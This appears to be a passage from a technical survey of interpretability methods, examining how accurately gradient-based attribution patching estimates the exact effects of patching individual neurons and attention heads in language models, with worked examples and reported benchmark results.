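Saturation occurs when an activation starts on a flat part of a nonlinear function and the patch moves it onto a steep part, or the reverse. For example, a neuron with a GELU nonlinearity and output $m$ might have a pre-activation of −3 in one run and 2 in the other.

| Patch to the pre-activation | True change in $m$ | Gradient estimate | Estimate with the second-order term |
|---|---|---|---|
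| From −3 to 2 | 1.96 | −0.06 | −0.45 |
| From 2 to −3 | −1.96 | −5.43 | −6.78 |

For a patch that moves a GELU neuron's input from −3 to 2, the gradient estimate is the slope at −3, which is −0.012, times five, or −0.06. This estimate has the wrong sign, and its magnitude is about 33 times too small. The slope at 2 is 1.085, so the estimate for the reverse patch is almost three times too large. Adding the second-order term makes both estimates worse, because the curvature at the starting point is a poor guide to the function five units away. Zhang and Wang's Hessian correction therefore has a version that splits a large patch into smaller steps.

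Scoring the post-activation removes this error. The two forward passes already give the neuron's outputs, −0.004 and 1.954, so their difference of 1.96 needs no approximation. Only the part of the model after the neuron is still approximated as linear. In this example that part is linear, so the score is 1.96 in one direction and −1.96 in the other.

IG on this one neuron also recovers the exact change, even when computed from the pre-activation. GELU's average slope between −3 and 2 is 0.392, and multiplying it by the interval's width of 5 gives 1.96. Averaging the slope at just five evenly spaced points (−2.5, −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5) gives the same answer to two decimal places.

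The post-activation score is accurate in this example, but it doesn't account for nonlinear functions later in the model. If patching our neuron moves the pre-activation of a later GELU neuron from −3 to 2, the gradient of $m$ is again multiplied by a slope of −0.012, and the score is wrong by the same factor as before.

Attention can saturate too. An attention head uses a softmax function to turn the scores of earlier tokens into positive weights that sum to 1. If only one token's score varies, its weight follows an S-shaped curve. Suppose that the score, measured relative to the other tokens, falls from 6 to −2. The weight drops from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88, but a linear estimate from the gradient at 6 gives a change of −0.02.

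Kramár and colleagues found many false negatives of this kind among the queries and keys, the vectors from which a head computes its attention scores. They fixed these by recomputing the attention weights exactly and using the gradient only for the steps after that. This is the attention counterpart of scoring a neuron's post-activation. It corrects the attribution scores of queries and keys, but an MLP neuron that influences a later head's query still gets its score from a gradient that passes through the softmax.

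Zhang and Wang argue that most of the error in attribution patching comes from the later network and that the component's own nonlinearity matters much less. Across three model families, the second derivative of the whole network was 2 to 66 times as large as that of the activation function, and the two were almost uncorrelated ($r = 0.04$). For MLP neurons, this comparison is less decisive than it looks. If $f$ is the activation function, $z$ the pre-activation and $a = f(z)$, the chain rule gives

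$$\frac{d^2m}{dz^2} = \frac{d^2m}{da^2}\,f'(z)^2 + \frac{dm}{da}\,f''(z).$$

The last term is the contribution of the neuron's own nonlinearity, and it includes the factor $dm/da$, which differs greatly between neurons. Correlating the total with $f''(z)$ alone omits this factor, so a weak correlation does not show that the neuron's own contribution is small. In the paper's results for neurons, the second-order correction improved pre-activation scores a great deal but post-activation scores hardly at all, which suggests that the neuron's own nonlinearity caused much of the pre-activation error.

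### Gating and normalisation

Gated MLP blocks add another source of curvature. A gated neuron's activation is $sv$, where $s$ is the gate's output and $v$ is the linear factor. If patching an earlier neuron moves $s$ from 0 to 2 and $v$ from 0 to 3, the gated neuron's activation rises from 0 to 6. The linear estimate of this change is $v\,\delta_s + s\,\delta_v$, which is 0 because both factors start at 0. In the reverse direction, the estimate is −12 and the true change is −6.

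The error is $\delta_s\delta_v = 6$ in both cases, and it would arise even if $s$ and $v$ responded linearly. For large positive inputs, Swish is close to the identity function, so a SwiGLU neuron behaves almost like a product of two linear functions. A ReLU neuron is exactly linear in that region and would produce no error. Scoring the post-activation avoids the error from the product inside the scored neuron, but patching that neuron may change both factors in every later gated neuron that responds to it.

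Normalisation introduces curvature because it divides the whole residual stream by a measure of its size. Take a stream with a component $t$ along the direction of interest and a remainder of size 1. After normalisation, the component is proportional to

$$\frac{t}{\sqrt{t^2+1}}.$$

If a patch raises $t$ from 0 to 3, this quantity rises by 0.95, but the gradient at 0 predicts a rise of 3. If a patch lowers $t$ from 3 to 0, the quantity falls by 0.95, but the gradient at 3 predicts a fall of 0.09.

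A single neuron rarely dominates the stream in this way. If the rest of the stream has size 100 and the neuron adds 1 at right angles to it, the linear estimate is wrong by only about 0.005 percent. The error is much larger when researchers patch the entire stream. If the source and destination streams have equal length and are perpendicular, for example, the linear estimate adds the new content without removing the old. This happens because changing a vector's length leaves its normalised version unchanged, so the derivative of the normalisation step is zero along the stream's current direction. Nanda suggested treating the divisor as a constant, which gives exactly the right answer in this case. Kramár and colleagues expect this change to help mainly with patches to the residual stream, but they left the test to future work.

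### Cancellation

A neuron's direct and indirect effects on $m$ may have opposite signs. Suppose the direct effect is +1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.95, for a total of 0.05. If the gradient estimate is exact for the direct effect but 5 percent too large in size for the indirect effect, it gives −0.9975 for the indirect effect and 0.0025 for the total, which is one twentieth of the true value. If the estimate of the indirect effect were instead 5 percent too small in size, the estimated total would be 0.0975, about twice the true value.

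The estimate of each part is good, with an absolute error of less than 0.05. An error of this size can still distort the ranking because most neurons have small effects, so a value of 0.05 may place a neuron near the top when 0.0025 would not. Kramár and colleagues identify cancellation as a second major cause of false negatives, alongside saturation. They write the total gradient as a sum over all routes from the neuron to the output, with one route for each subset of later layers. A neuron followed by ten layers has 1,024 routes, so large terms can cancel in many ways.

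To test this explanation, they examined three neurons in the 12-billion-parameter model Pythia-12B on a prompt pair about cities and countries. These were the worst false negatives that they could repair with GradDrop, which recomputes the gradient with one layer's contribution blocked at a time. In two of the neurons, the direct effect was 5.35 and 12.2 times as large as the total effect, so indirect effects must have cancelled most of it. The third had no direct effect, so cancellation could explain it only if the neuron's indirect effects cancelled one another.

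Whether the effects cancel this closely usually depends on the prompt. Kramár and colleagues found that GradDrop helped less when they averaged scores over many prompt pairs, since a neuron whose effects cancel on one pair may get an accurate score on another. Choosing a target closer to the neuron also helps, because there are fewer layers in between to create an indirect effect.

### Redundancy

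Two neurons are redundant if either alone can produce the same output as both together. For example, suppose $m = \min(1, a+b)$ and both activations equal 1. Their sum is 2, where the function is flat, so both derivatives are 0. Patching either activation to 0 leaves $m$ at 1, because the other is enough to keep it there, but patching both lowers $m$ to 0. If both activations start at 0 instead, each derivative is 1, and patching either activation to 1 raises $m$ to 1.

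| Method | Both start at 1, source values are 0 | Both start at 0, source values are 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient score for each neuron | 0 | 1 |
| Exact patching of each neuron alone | 0 | 1 |
| IG that moves both together, score for each | −0.5 | 0.5 |
| Exact patching of both together | −1 | 1 |

The gradient score agrees with single-neuron patching in both columns. Both methods miss both neurons when the neurons start at 1 and find both when they start at 0, though the scores then add up to 2 for a total change of 1. A function that needs both neurons, such as $m = \max(0, a+b-1)$, has the opposite pattern, because removing either neuron lowers $m$ by 1 but restoring either one alone has no effect. Scoring neurons in both directions can therefore catch both patterns.

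IG avoids the zeros because its path passes through the region where $m$ still responds. When both activations rise together from 0 to 1, each derivative is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second half, so each neuron gets 0.5. The scores add up to the total change of 1. This summation property holds for any smooth $m$, and for functions like this one that are smooth apart from a few kinks. If $a(\alpha)$ is a straight path from the destination activations to the source activations, the chain rule gives

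$$\frac{d}{d\alpha}\,m(a(\alpha)) = \sum_i \frac{\partial m}{\partial a_i}\left(a_i^{\text{source}} - a_i^{\text{dest}}\right).$$

Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives the total change in $m$, and integrating each term on the right gives one neuron's IG score. In practice, the integrals are estimated from a finite number of points, so the scores sum to the total change only approximately. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of attribution methods, stress that a property like this is a theorem about the method and holds for any model or dataset. It is therefore not evidence that the scores match the effects of patching individual neurons. In the example, no single-neuron patch changes $m$ by 0.5.

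Exact interventions can also miss an input's contribution when another input can play the same role. Hao (2020), in *Evaluating Attribution Methods using White-Box LSTMs*, set the weights of small recurrent networks by hand so that the correct explanation was known. One task was to detect whether certain pairs of letters appeared in order, such as an "a" followed later by a "b". In the input "aacb", either "a" can complete the pair, so blanking out one of them leaves the answer unchanged.

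Hao tested five methods on the networks' inputs, including IG and occlusion, which replaces an input with zeros and measures the change. All five produced some wrong explanations, although the networks solved their tasks perfectly. Because occlusion is a real intervention, its errors show that replacing gradients with interventions does not fully solve the problem. The tests covered input letters in a type of network that predates transformers, so we cannot infer from them how often redundancy affects MLP neurons.

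### Compensation by later layers

After an intervention on a language model, later components can make up for part of what was lost. *The Hydra Effect* (McGrath, Rahtz et al., 2023) found that when one attention layer was ablated, another compensated. It also found that late MLP blocks act as a counterbalance by reducing the score of the most likely next token. Both effects occurred in models trained without dropout, which switches off random units during training and so might teach a model to cope with missing parts.

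Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured how much a model compensates when a single attention head is ablated. They ran Pythia-1B on a million tokens of its training data and ablated one head at a time by replacing its output with the same head's output on unrelated text. They defined self-repair as the change in the correct token's logit minus the change in the head's direct effect on that logit. If ablating a head removes a direct contribution of 0.5 but lowers the logit by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

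Many heads in later layers showed self-repair, but it was usually incomplete and varied greatly between tokens. Sometimes the repair exceeded the head's original contribution, so removing the head improved the prediction. Some of the repair came from sparse sets of MLP neurons, which differed between prompts. These neurons normally erase part of a head's output, so they have less to erase when the head is removed.

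Rushing and Nanda attribute possibly 30 percent of the self-repair of direct effects to the final normalisation step. For a head whose output goes straight to the end of the model, they derive

$$\Delta\text{logit} = \left(\frac{S}{S'}-1\right)\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE},$$

where $S$ and $S'$ are the normalisation divisors before and after ablation, and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the head's direct effect. Removing a head often makes the stream smaller, so the divisor shrinks and everything that remains is scaled up. Take an original logit of 15 and a direct effect of 0.5 (invented numbers). If $S/S'$ is 1.02, the logit falls by 0.21 instead of 0.5. A change of only 2 percent in the divisor hides more than half of the loss.

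How often the divisor shrinks depends on the type of ablation. One test used the 2 percent of tokens on which a head in Pythia-160M had its highest direct effect. The divisor shrank on about 91 percent of these tokens when activations from other text replaced the head's own, on 99 percent with mean ablation and on all of them with zero ablation.

Gradient scores and patching both follow a change through the later layers, so both include compensation in a component's effect and can agree despite it. If the neurons that erase a component's output respond to it linearly, the gradient estimates their response correctly. The estimate is wrong if they respond nonlinearly, for instance if they switch off after a large patch but hardly react to a small change. Compensation also makes gradient scores vulnerable to cancellation, because it gives the component an indirect effect that opposes its direct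 effect.

Kramár and colleagues acknowledge that compensation can make exact patching understate the importance of a component that has a large direct effect. Their own tests would not detect this error because they use exact patching as the reference. It is uncertain how much compensation matters for single MLP neurons, since the evidence comes from removing attention heads or whole layers, and removing one neuron usually changes the residual stream much less.

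### What the impossibility theorem implies for neurons

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, prove that a popular class of methods can do no better than guessing at some basic questions about a model. The class includes IG and SHAP, a method that averages a feature's contribution over many combinations of other features. For every method in the class, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output on a baseline. The methods are also linear, meaning that if the model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, a feature's score depends only on its own function.

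The questions concern the model's behaviour near a given input. A user might ask whether raising one feature slightly would raise the output, and try to answer from the attribution scores alone. A test has high specificity if it rarely answers yes when the truth is no, and high sensitivity if it usually answers yes when the truth is yes. The theorem takes the worst case over all the models in a sufficiently flexible class and concludes that

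$$\text{specificity} \le 1 - \text{sensitivity}.$$

Someone who ignored the scores and tossed a coin would achieve equality.

The proof constructs models with any desired combination of score and local behaviour. This is possible because IG depends on the whole path between the baseline and the input, so changing the function away from the input can give the score any chosen value without affecting behaviour near the input. For example, suppose $m(a) = 3a - 2a^2$, with an input of $a = 1$ and a baseline of 0. The IG score is $m(1) - m(0) = 1$, but the slope at 1 is −1, so raising $a$ slightly lowers $m$. Bilodeau and colleagues also prove that for small enough changes the plain gradient always detects whether the output is sensitive to a feature.

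These failures also occur outside contrived functions. For a simple family of polynomials with random coefficients, any method with the two properties gets the sign of the slope wrong between a quarter and half of the time. In tests on ten networks trained on each of eight standard datasets, IG and SHAP performed close to chance at predicting which way to change a feature and whether the output was sensitive to it. Plain gradients could do better on simple tabular data, but on images every method was close to chance.

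We can apply the result to neurons by treating the activations in one MLP block as the input features and the rest of the model as the function. The result then covers IG in principle, but not attribution patching or gradient times activation, because the scores from those two methods do not generally add up to the change in $m$.

However, the choice of intervention matters more than the choice of attribution method. The theorem concerns small changes around the current activation and assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of those changes. This fits steering, where someone wants to know whether slightly raising a neuron's activation would raise $m$. Activation patching instead measures the effect of setting the neuron to its source value, which is IG's baseline in this setting. The theorem does not apply there, because a range wide enough to include the baseline violates its assumption.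 In the quadratic example, the score of 1 poorly predicts the effect of a small change but exactly matches the size of the effect of setting the neuron to 0.

IG scores for a whole block do not always determine the effect of patching a single neuron. For example, if the activations $a$ and $b$ of two neurons both move from 0 to 1, the functions $\min(1, a+b)$ and $(a+b)/2$ both give each neuron an IG score of 0.5. Setting one neuron back to 0 lowers the second function by 0.5 but leaves the first unchanged.

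The theorem's assumption about flexible models also fits neurons imperfectly. It requires the class to include functions that, near the current activations, depend on only one chosen feature. Since an MLP block usually has more neurons than the residual stream has dimensions, one neuron's output vector is generally a combination of the others'. Small changes in the other neurons can then cancel the chosen neuron's contribution exactly. Everything after the block depends only on the total, so with the output weights fixed, no later computation can respond to that neuron alone. The proof would therefore need a different construction for neurons. This gap does not show that IG is reliable for neurons, but it makes direct comparisons with patching more relevant evidence.

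Two other objections to feature attribution apply less strongly to neurons. Sarpong and Commey warn that most attribution methods describe associations and become causal only under assumptions about how the data arose. Inside a network, researchers know the computation and can set a neuron's activation themselves, so a derivative with respect to that activation does describe a small intervention. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that no ranking can be faithful, stable and complete when features are strongly correlated. Its argument relies on there being several equally good models that use the features differently, so the result is a serious problem for claims about the data or a training method, but less so for a study of one fixed model.

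### Which errors patching can correct

Exact patching corrects the errors caused by saturation, gating, normalisation and imprecise cancellation, because it reruns the later layers instead of approximating them. Patching only the neurons with the highest gradient scores still misses false negatives, which are neurons with a large effect but a low score. Finding those requires patching further down the ranking or using a better estimate.

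When neurons are redundant, patching them one at a time would not reveal their joint role, because each single effect is zero. Researchers have to change several neurons together, and the effect of a joint patch is not generally the sum of the single effects. For two neurons $i$ and $j$, the Taylor expansion contains the term $\delta_i H_{ij} \delta_j$, which does not appear when either neuron changes alone. The 37,888 neurons in the number-comparison study form about 718 million pairs, so testing every pair is impractical, and there are far more groups of three or more. When later layers compensate for a change to a neuron, patching correctly measures the net effect after they respond. To find what the neuron contributed before that response, a researcher needs to measure the direct effect or hold the later layers fixed.

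Exact patching also has limits, because its result depends on the source value and because inserting one neuron's value from another run can create a combination of activations that neither prompt would produce. A gradient score that estimates the patch perfectly has the same limits. A study that reports close agreement between gradient scores and patching has therefore tested only the linear approximation. In the redundancy example with both neurons at 1, the two methods agree perfectly, but both give a score of 0 to the only two neurons that determine $m$.

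## Gradient scores measured against exact patching

Researchers can measure the error of a gradient score by patching the same component exactly and comparing the two numbers. Few have done this for single MLP neurons because it takes so much compute. Most published comparisons are of attention heads, whole layers, or edges (the connections that carry one component's output to another). A head or a layer usually changes the residual stream far more than one neuron does, so these results are only indirect evidence about neurons.

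### An early comparison on edges

*Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery* (Syed, Rager and Conmy, 2023) scored the edges of a small transformer that completes Python documentation. Patching an edge changes what one component receives from another without changing the sender's other connections. The model had four attention layers and no MLP blocks, so the comparison involved no MLP neurons.

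The gradient scores agreed only weakly with the exact effects ($R^2$ = 0.27). The best-fitting line had a slope of 0.531, which Syed and colleagues took to mean that attribution patching makes edges look about twice as important as they are.

The slope alone does not support that reading. In an ordinary least-squares fit, the slope equals the correlation times the ratio of the two sets of scores' standard deviations. An $R^2$ of 0.27 implies a correlation of about 0.52, which, given the slope, makes the ratio about 1.02. The two sets of scores were almost equally spread out, and the slope was shallow because the points were scattered around the line.

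The outliers provide better evidence of overestimation. When Syed and colleagues moved one outlying edge gradually from its clean value to its corrupted value, the target score's curve flattened out, so its initial slope predicted too large a change. The other outlying edges behaved the same way. The gradient scores still recovered known circuits about as well as a much slower search based on exact patching.

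### Ranking MLP neurons in the Pythia models

Kramár and colleagues provide the most direct evidence on how well gradients rank neurons. They used Pythia models with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, treated each neuron at each token position as a separate component, and scored its post-activation. They tested neurons in three settings:

- a single prompt pair in which the model names the country for a city (Barcelona in one prompt, Beijing in the other);
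- a pair of unrelated text fragments;
- 100 prompt pairs in which the model has to choose between "a" and "an".

Their measure was the number of forward passes needed to find the $K$ neurons with the largest true effects. It includes the compute used to produce the estimates and to patch neurons one by one from the top of the estimated ranking. With a perfect ranking and estimates that took no compute, the total would be $K$ passes. If the estimates put the tenth most important neuron in 400th place, finding the top ten takes at least 400 passes. False negatives can therefore raise the total sharply, but errors in the size of a score don't affect it as long as the order is right.

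Attribution patching found the top neurons with less compute than every alternative tested, including patching neurons in random order, in blocks, and in random subsets. It was only somewhat less effective on the unrelated fragments, where the two prompts differ in almost every respect. The remaining false negatives were a small minority of the top neurons, but attribution patching ranked some of them very low.

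GradDrop, their remedy for cancellation, repeats the backward pass with one layer blocked at a time. If $\hat\Delta_i^{(\ell)}$ is the estimate for neuron $i$ with layer $\ell$ blocked, the GradDrop score in a model with $L$ layers is

$$\frac{1}{L-1}\sum_{\ell=1}^{L}\left|\hat\Delta_i^{(\ell)}\right|.$$

The divisor is $L-1$ because blocking the neuron's own layer always gives zero.

The neuron in the earlier cancellation example had a true effect of 0.05 and an estimated effect of 0.0025. Suppose the model has 12 layers and the whole indirect effect passes through one of them. Blocking that layer leaves only the direct effect of 1.00, blocking the neuron's own layer leaves 0, and blocking any of the other ten leaves 0.0025. The GradDrop score is 1.025 divided by 11, or about 0.093. This is almost twice the true effect, but high enough to flag the neuron for patching.

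On the city prompts, GradDrop greatly improved the ranks of the worst false negatives in Pythia-12B. Two of them had direct effects many times as large as their total effects. The median ratio among neurons with any direct effect was 0.77, so such close cancellation between direct and indirect effects is unusual. GradDrop adds up to one backward pass per layer, and reusing intermediate results roughly halves the added computation. Kramár and colleagues recommend GradDrop for single prompt pairs and plain attribution patching for neurons scored over many pairs.

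### Bounding what the search missed

To check for important neurons further down the list, Kramár and colleagues devised a statistical test for the neurons that nobody has patched individually.

The method patches many random subsets of components, with each component having a small chance (1 or 3 percent in the experiments) of being in any given subset. It estimates a neuron's effect by subtracting the average effect of the subsets that exclude the neuron from the average effect of those that include it. This estimate is unbiased if the effects of different neurons add up. Every forward pass provides some information about every neuron, so the method needs far fewer passes than patching neurons one at a time.

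A researcher then tests whether the data are compatible with an unverified neuron having a true effect of at least $\theta$. The smallest $\theta$ for which the test rules this out for every unverified neuron is an upper bound on the largest missed effect. The researcher doesn't need to correct for the number of neurons tested, because the test has to succeed for all of them.

Kramár and colleagues computed such bounds for components outside the top 1,024, at confidence levels of 90, 99 and 99.9 percent. In one example with a single prompt pair, they found the largest false negative reasonably early. In another, which used a set of prompt pairs and had no large false negative, the bound kept falling as they collected more samples.

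The bound depends on effects being roughly additive. If neurons interact in pairs, the expected error in a neuron's estimated effect equals the inclusion probability times the sum of its interactions with all the others. With a probability of 0.01 and interactions that sum to 2, the expected error is 0.02. The test also assumes that the averages are approximately normally distributed. Because it bounds the effect of patching one neuron at a time, it can miss redundant neurons that matter only together.

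Kramár and colleagues showed that attribution patching is an efficient way to find important neurons in the Pythia models, but not how accurate the individual scores are. They compared ranks and did not report how close the sizes of the estimated effects were to the true ones. They also did not count false positives, which verification removes anyway.

### Estimating the error with second derivatives

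Zhang and Wang measured how large the errors were in models from five families, with 124 million to 9 billion parameters. Their target was the log-probability of the correct next token. On most tasks they corrupted a prompt by replacing one token with a random one, but on a name-completion task they swapped the names.

They also tried to remove the error. As the Taylor expansion above shows, the largest term that attribution patching leaves out is usually the second-order term, so they add it back:

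$$\hat\Delta_{\text{corrected}} = g\cdot\delta + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\delta^{\top}H\delta.$$

The full Hessian $H$ of a large model is too big to compute, but the formula uses only the Hessian-vector product $H\delta$. To compute it, one backpropagates from $m$ to get the gradient $g$, keeping a record of that computation, and then backpropagates from $g\cdot\delta$ to get $H\delta$. The dot product of $H\delta$ with $\delta$ gives the missing term. On Pythia-410M, the corrected scores took 2.2 seconds per prompt, compared with 0.8 seconds for plain attribution patching.

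The same term yields a warning sign, which Zhang and Wang call the reliability score:

$$\tilde R = \frac{\left|\delta^{\top}H\delta\right|}{2\left|g\cdot\delta\right|}.$$

$\tilde R$ is the size of the correction relative to the original estimate. A high value means the estimate is unreliable, despite the metric's name. At $\tilde R = 0.1$, the correction changes the estimate by 10 percent. When $\tilde R$ is near 1, the correction may double the estimate or cancel it.

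A large patch can make the correction itself inaccurate. The multi-step version divides the patch into $n$ equal steps, computes a new gradient and Hessian-vector product at the start of each, and adds up the results. If $K$ is again the maximum rate at which the Hessian changes, each step leaves an error of at most $K(\lVert\delta\rVert/n)^3/6$. There are $n$ steps, so the total error is at most

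$$\frac{K\lVert\delta\rVert^3}{6n^2}.$$

Doubling the number of steps therefore cuts the bound to a quarter. In the earlier example of a GELU neuron whose pre-activation moves from −3 to 2, the true change is 1.96. The one-step correction gives −0.45, whereas five steps give 1.97.

### Before and after the neuron's nonlinearity

Zhang and Wang report median errors for several kinds of component. The reduction in the last column is the median improvement per prompt.

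| Component | Model | Attribution patching error | Error after one-step correction | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation neurons | GPT-2 Small | 32.8% | 12.1% | 63.1% |
| Pre-activation neurons | Pythia-410M | 35.2% | 11.7% | 66.7% |
| Pre-activation neurons | Pythia-2.8B | 35.4% | 15.6% | 55.8% |
| Post-activation neurons | Pythia-410M | 4.3% | 4.0% | 7.0% |
| Post-activation neurons | Pythia-2.8B | 6.2% | 6.1% | 2.2% |
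| Attention heads | GPT-2 Small | 5.1% | 1.3% | 74.5% |
| Attention heads | Pythia-410M | 4.1% | 1.1% | 72.0% |
| Whole residual stream | Pythia-410M | 45.4% | 13.6% | 70.0% |
| MLP block output | Qwen2.5-1.5B | 45.6% | 15.7% | 68.0% |

For neurons, switching from pre-activations to post-activations reduces error more than adding the Hessian correction does. On Pythia-2.8B, the switch lowers the median error from 35.4 to 6.2 percent with no extra compute. Keeping the pre-activations and adding the correction lowers it only to 15.6 percent and takes almost three times as long as plain attribution patching.

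Scoring neurons after the nonlinearity instead of before it reduces the error by more than four fifths. This change would barely help if most of the error in pre-activation scores came from the later network, so the result adds to the earlier doubts about the claim that most of the error comes from there.

Zhang and Wang also argue against local explanations because a local correction, which estimated the error as $\tfrac{1}{2}f''(z)\delta^2$, produced errors above 750 percent. But this formula, like their correlation with $f''(z)$, leaves out the factor $dm/da$. If that factor is 0.01, the correction is 100 times too large. The failure is therefore weak evidence against a local correction with the right scale.

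Their own results provide a cleaner test, in which they scored 128 pre-activation neurons in the last MLP block of Pythia-410M using several targets. With a raw logit as the target, only the final normalisation and a linear map come after the neuron, and normalisation adds very little curvature when a single neuron changes. The error was still 33.3 percent, close to the 35.2 percent for neurons throughout the model, so almost all of this error must come from the neurons' own GELU. Using the log-probability, which adds a softmax, raised the error to 40.9 percent, so later nonlinearities also contribute.

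The claim holds for attention heads and post-activation neurons. This is almost inevitable, because Zhang and Wang patch a head's output after its softmax and a neuron's activation after its GELU, so any remaining error has to come from later computation.

All the neurons in the table come from GPT-2 and Pythia, which have plain GELU blocks. Zhang and Wang write that the same pattern holds in gated architectures, but their results for the gated models Qwen and Gemma cover only attention heads and whole MLP outputs. These results do not show that gradient scores for a gated neuron's post-activation have a typical error of 4 to 6 percent.

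### Errors among the components with the largest effects

Zhang and Wang also report a top-5 error, because a median describes a typical component and a search depends on the few with the largest effects. The top-5 error is the average absolute error of the scores for the five components with the largest true effects, divided by the range of all the true effects. These results are for attention heads only. The table gives a selection, including GIM, a method that changes how gradients pass backwards through attention.

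| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1% | 12.0% | 3.0% | 54.7% |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3% | 47.5% | 18.0% | 34.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8% | 8.4% | 3.5% | 30.6% |
| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7% | 43.2% | 40.7% | 77.7% |
| Pythia-410M, facts | 68.7% | 65.6% | 64.4% | 75.1% |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8% | 57.0% | 56.9% | 89.5% |

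These errors are far larger than the medians. For attention heads in Pythia-410M, the median error was 4.1 percent, but the top-5 error on 55 factual prompts was 68.7 percent. Attribution patching identified only 31 percent of the top five heads on those prompts, compared with 88 percent on the name-completion task in GPT-2. It can therefore have a low median error and still misidentify many of the most important components.

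Gradient scores ranked all heads moderately well. Kendall's $\tau$, which measures agreement between two orderings, ranged from 0.35 on the Pythia-410M name task to 0.72 on the Gemma-2-2B factual task. The two methods put about 68 percent of all pairs of heads in the same order at 0.35, and about 86 percent at 0.72.

Head 11 in layer 4 of GPT-2 is an example of a false negative. It detects repeated words and helps with the name task, and its true effect of 0.765 ranked 7th among 144 heads. Attribution patching scored it 0.174 and ranked it 27th. The one-step correction raised the score to 0.404 and the rank to 12th. The head's reliability score was 1.32, which would have given a researcher who checked it reason to distrust the original estimate.

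However, linearisation may not explain all of the top-5 error. Zhang and Wang also ran integrated gradients with a separate path for each head, which should reproduce the exact patching effect given enough steps. On the Pythia-410M name task, the error was 17.3 percent with 10 steps and 18.5 percent with 35. On the Gemma-2-2B factual task, it was 40.6 percent with 10 steps. Unless the target changes very abruptly along the path, more steps should have brought the error close to zero. Numerical noise or a mismatch between the integrated quantity and the patched one may account for part of the remaining error. The top-5 figures are therefore better for comparing methods than for judging how nonlinear the models are.

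The one-step correction can also increase the error. On the Pythia-410M name task, the patches were so large that the correction overshot and more than doubled the error. Using five steps instead of one fixed this.

Zhang and Wang compared GIM with plain attribution patching on 13 combinations of model and task, and GIM did worse on 12. The exception was GPT-2 on a task that requires giving a year later than a given one. GIM also recovered fewer of the top heads in 17 of 18 comparisons, and the largest gap was 21.8 percentage points, in Llama-3.1-8B. Its designers wanted it to find good circuits rather than score single components accurately, so it could still be useful for that purpose.

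The only comparison that includes neurons gave the opposite result. On 20 prompts in Pythia-410M, GIM lowered the median error for heads from 4.4 to 2.6 percent and for pre-activation neurons from 35.2 to 31.4 percent, though the confidence intervals for neurons overlap. GIM may improve typical scores while distorting those of the most important heads. No results are available to show whether it helps or harms the scores of post-activation neurons, which matter most here.

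The same 20-prompt comparison includes AtP*, Kramár and colleagues' combination of GradDrop and the attention correction. AtP* lowered the error for pre-activation neurons only to 33.8 percent. But Zhang and Wang wrote their own implementation, and they describe GradDrop as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes, whereas the original method blocks gradients through one layer at a time regardless of activation regions. The result is therefore weak evidence about GradDrop. Even the original GradDrop would hardly change a median error, because it targets rare cancellations.

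### Deciding which scores to distrust

Zhang and Wang tested whether the reliability score could detect estimates with a relative error above 50 percent among 3,600 heads and neurons in Pythia-410M. The AUC was 0.70, compared with 0.50 for chance. This means that a randomly chosen bad estimate had a higher score than a randomly chosen good one 70 percent of the time.

At a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 40 percent of the components. It caught 89 percent of the bad estimates (the recall), but only 36 percent of the flagged estimates were actually bad (the precision). These figures imply that about 16 percent of all estimates were bad, including about 3 percent of the unflagged ones. The score is therefore useful for ruling out errors but poor at identifying them.

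The test mixed neurons with heads, so it is uncertain how well the score works for neurons alone. Neurons scored before the nonlinearity have much larger errors than heads, so part of the success could come from telling the two groups apart. Zhang and Wang also report AUCs above 0.97 after excluding the quarter of components with the smallest patches or the smallest true effects. A researcher can exclude components with small patches in advance, but excluding those with small true effects requires computing the exact effects, which the method is meant to avoid.

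The score can also miss errors on large patches. When the GELU neuron in the earlier example moves from 2 to −3, the estimate is almost three times too large, but $\tilde R$ is only 0.25, which is below the 0.3 threshold, so the neuron isn't flagged.

Zhang and Wang recommend running attribution patching on every component and correcting only those with a high $\tilde R$. On the name task in GPT-2, correcting the heads above a threshold of 0.1 gave 97 percent of the full benefit with 28 percent of the computation. This saving is doubtful for the one-step correction, because $\tilde R$ contains the term that the correction adds, so computing the score already includes the work of computing the correction. Selecting components makes more sense when the follow-up is the multi-step version or an exact patch.

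For single neurons, an exact patch is usually the better follow-up. It takes one forward pass and has no approximation error, while a Hessian-vector product computed for one neuron requires at least an additional backward pass. The correction saves time only if one product serves many neurons, and this changes what it measures. If $\delta$ contains the changes to a whole set of neurons, the part of $\delta^{\top}H\delta$ that belongs to neuron $i$ is

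$$\delta_i\,(H\delta)_i = H_{ii}\,\delta_i^2 + \sum_{j\neq i}\delta_i H_{ij}\,\delta_j.$$

Patching neuron $i$ alone involves only the first term on the right. The other terms describe its interactions with neurons that remain unpatched. In an appendix, Zhang and Wang describe extracting the corrections for all components from such a joint product, although their main results count the computation separately for each head. A joint product is not the second-order correction for a single-neuron patch, but it may be a useful approximation when interactions are weak.

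Exact measurements can also improve the estimates for unpatched neurons. Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, patch a small sample of components exactly, learn how the gradient estimates tend to err, and correct the rest accordingly. Within single prompts, they test this on MLP neurons in Gemma-2-9B, Qwen3-14B and Qwen3-32B, with 256 exact measurements per layer. Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons in each MLP block, so at one token position the sample is less than 2 percent of a block. They also test carrying corrections from one prompt to another, but with attention heads rather than MLP neurons.

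The most important comparison in the design is with "verify-more", which spends the same budget on exactly patching the components with the highest gradient scores and leaves all the other estimates unchanged. This is close to what a careful researcher would do anyway. Learned correction and verify-more suit different aims. A learned correction can remove an error that many neurons share, such as estimates in one layer that are consistently 20 percent too high, and this would make scores from different layers easier to compare. But multiplying every score in a layer by the same number doesn't change their order within that layer. A small sample also can't reveal much about a neuron whose direct and indirect effects happen to cancel on one prompt, because its error is specific to that neuron.

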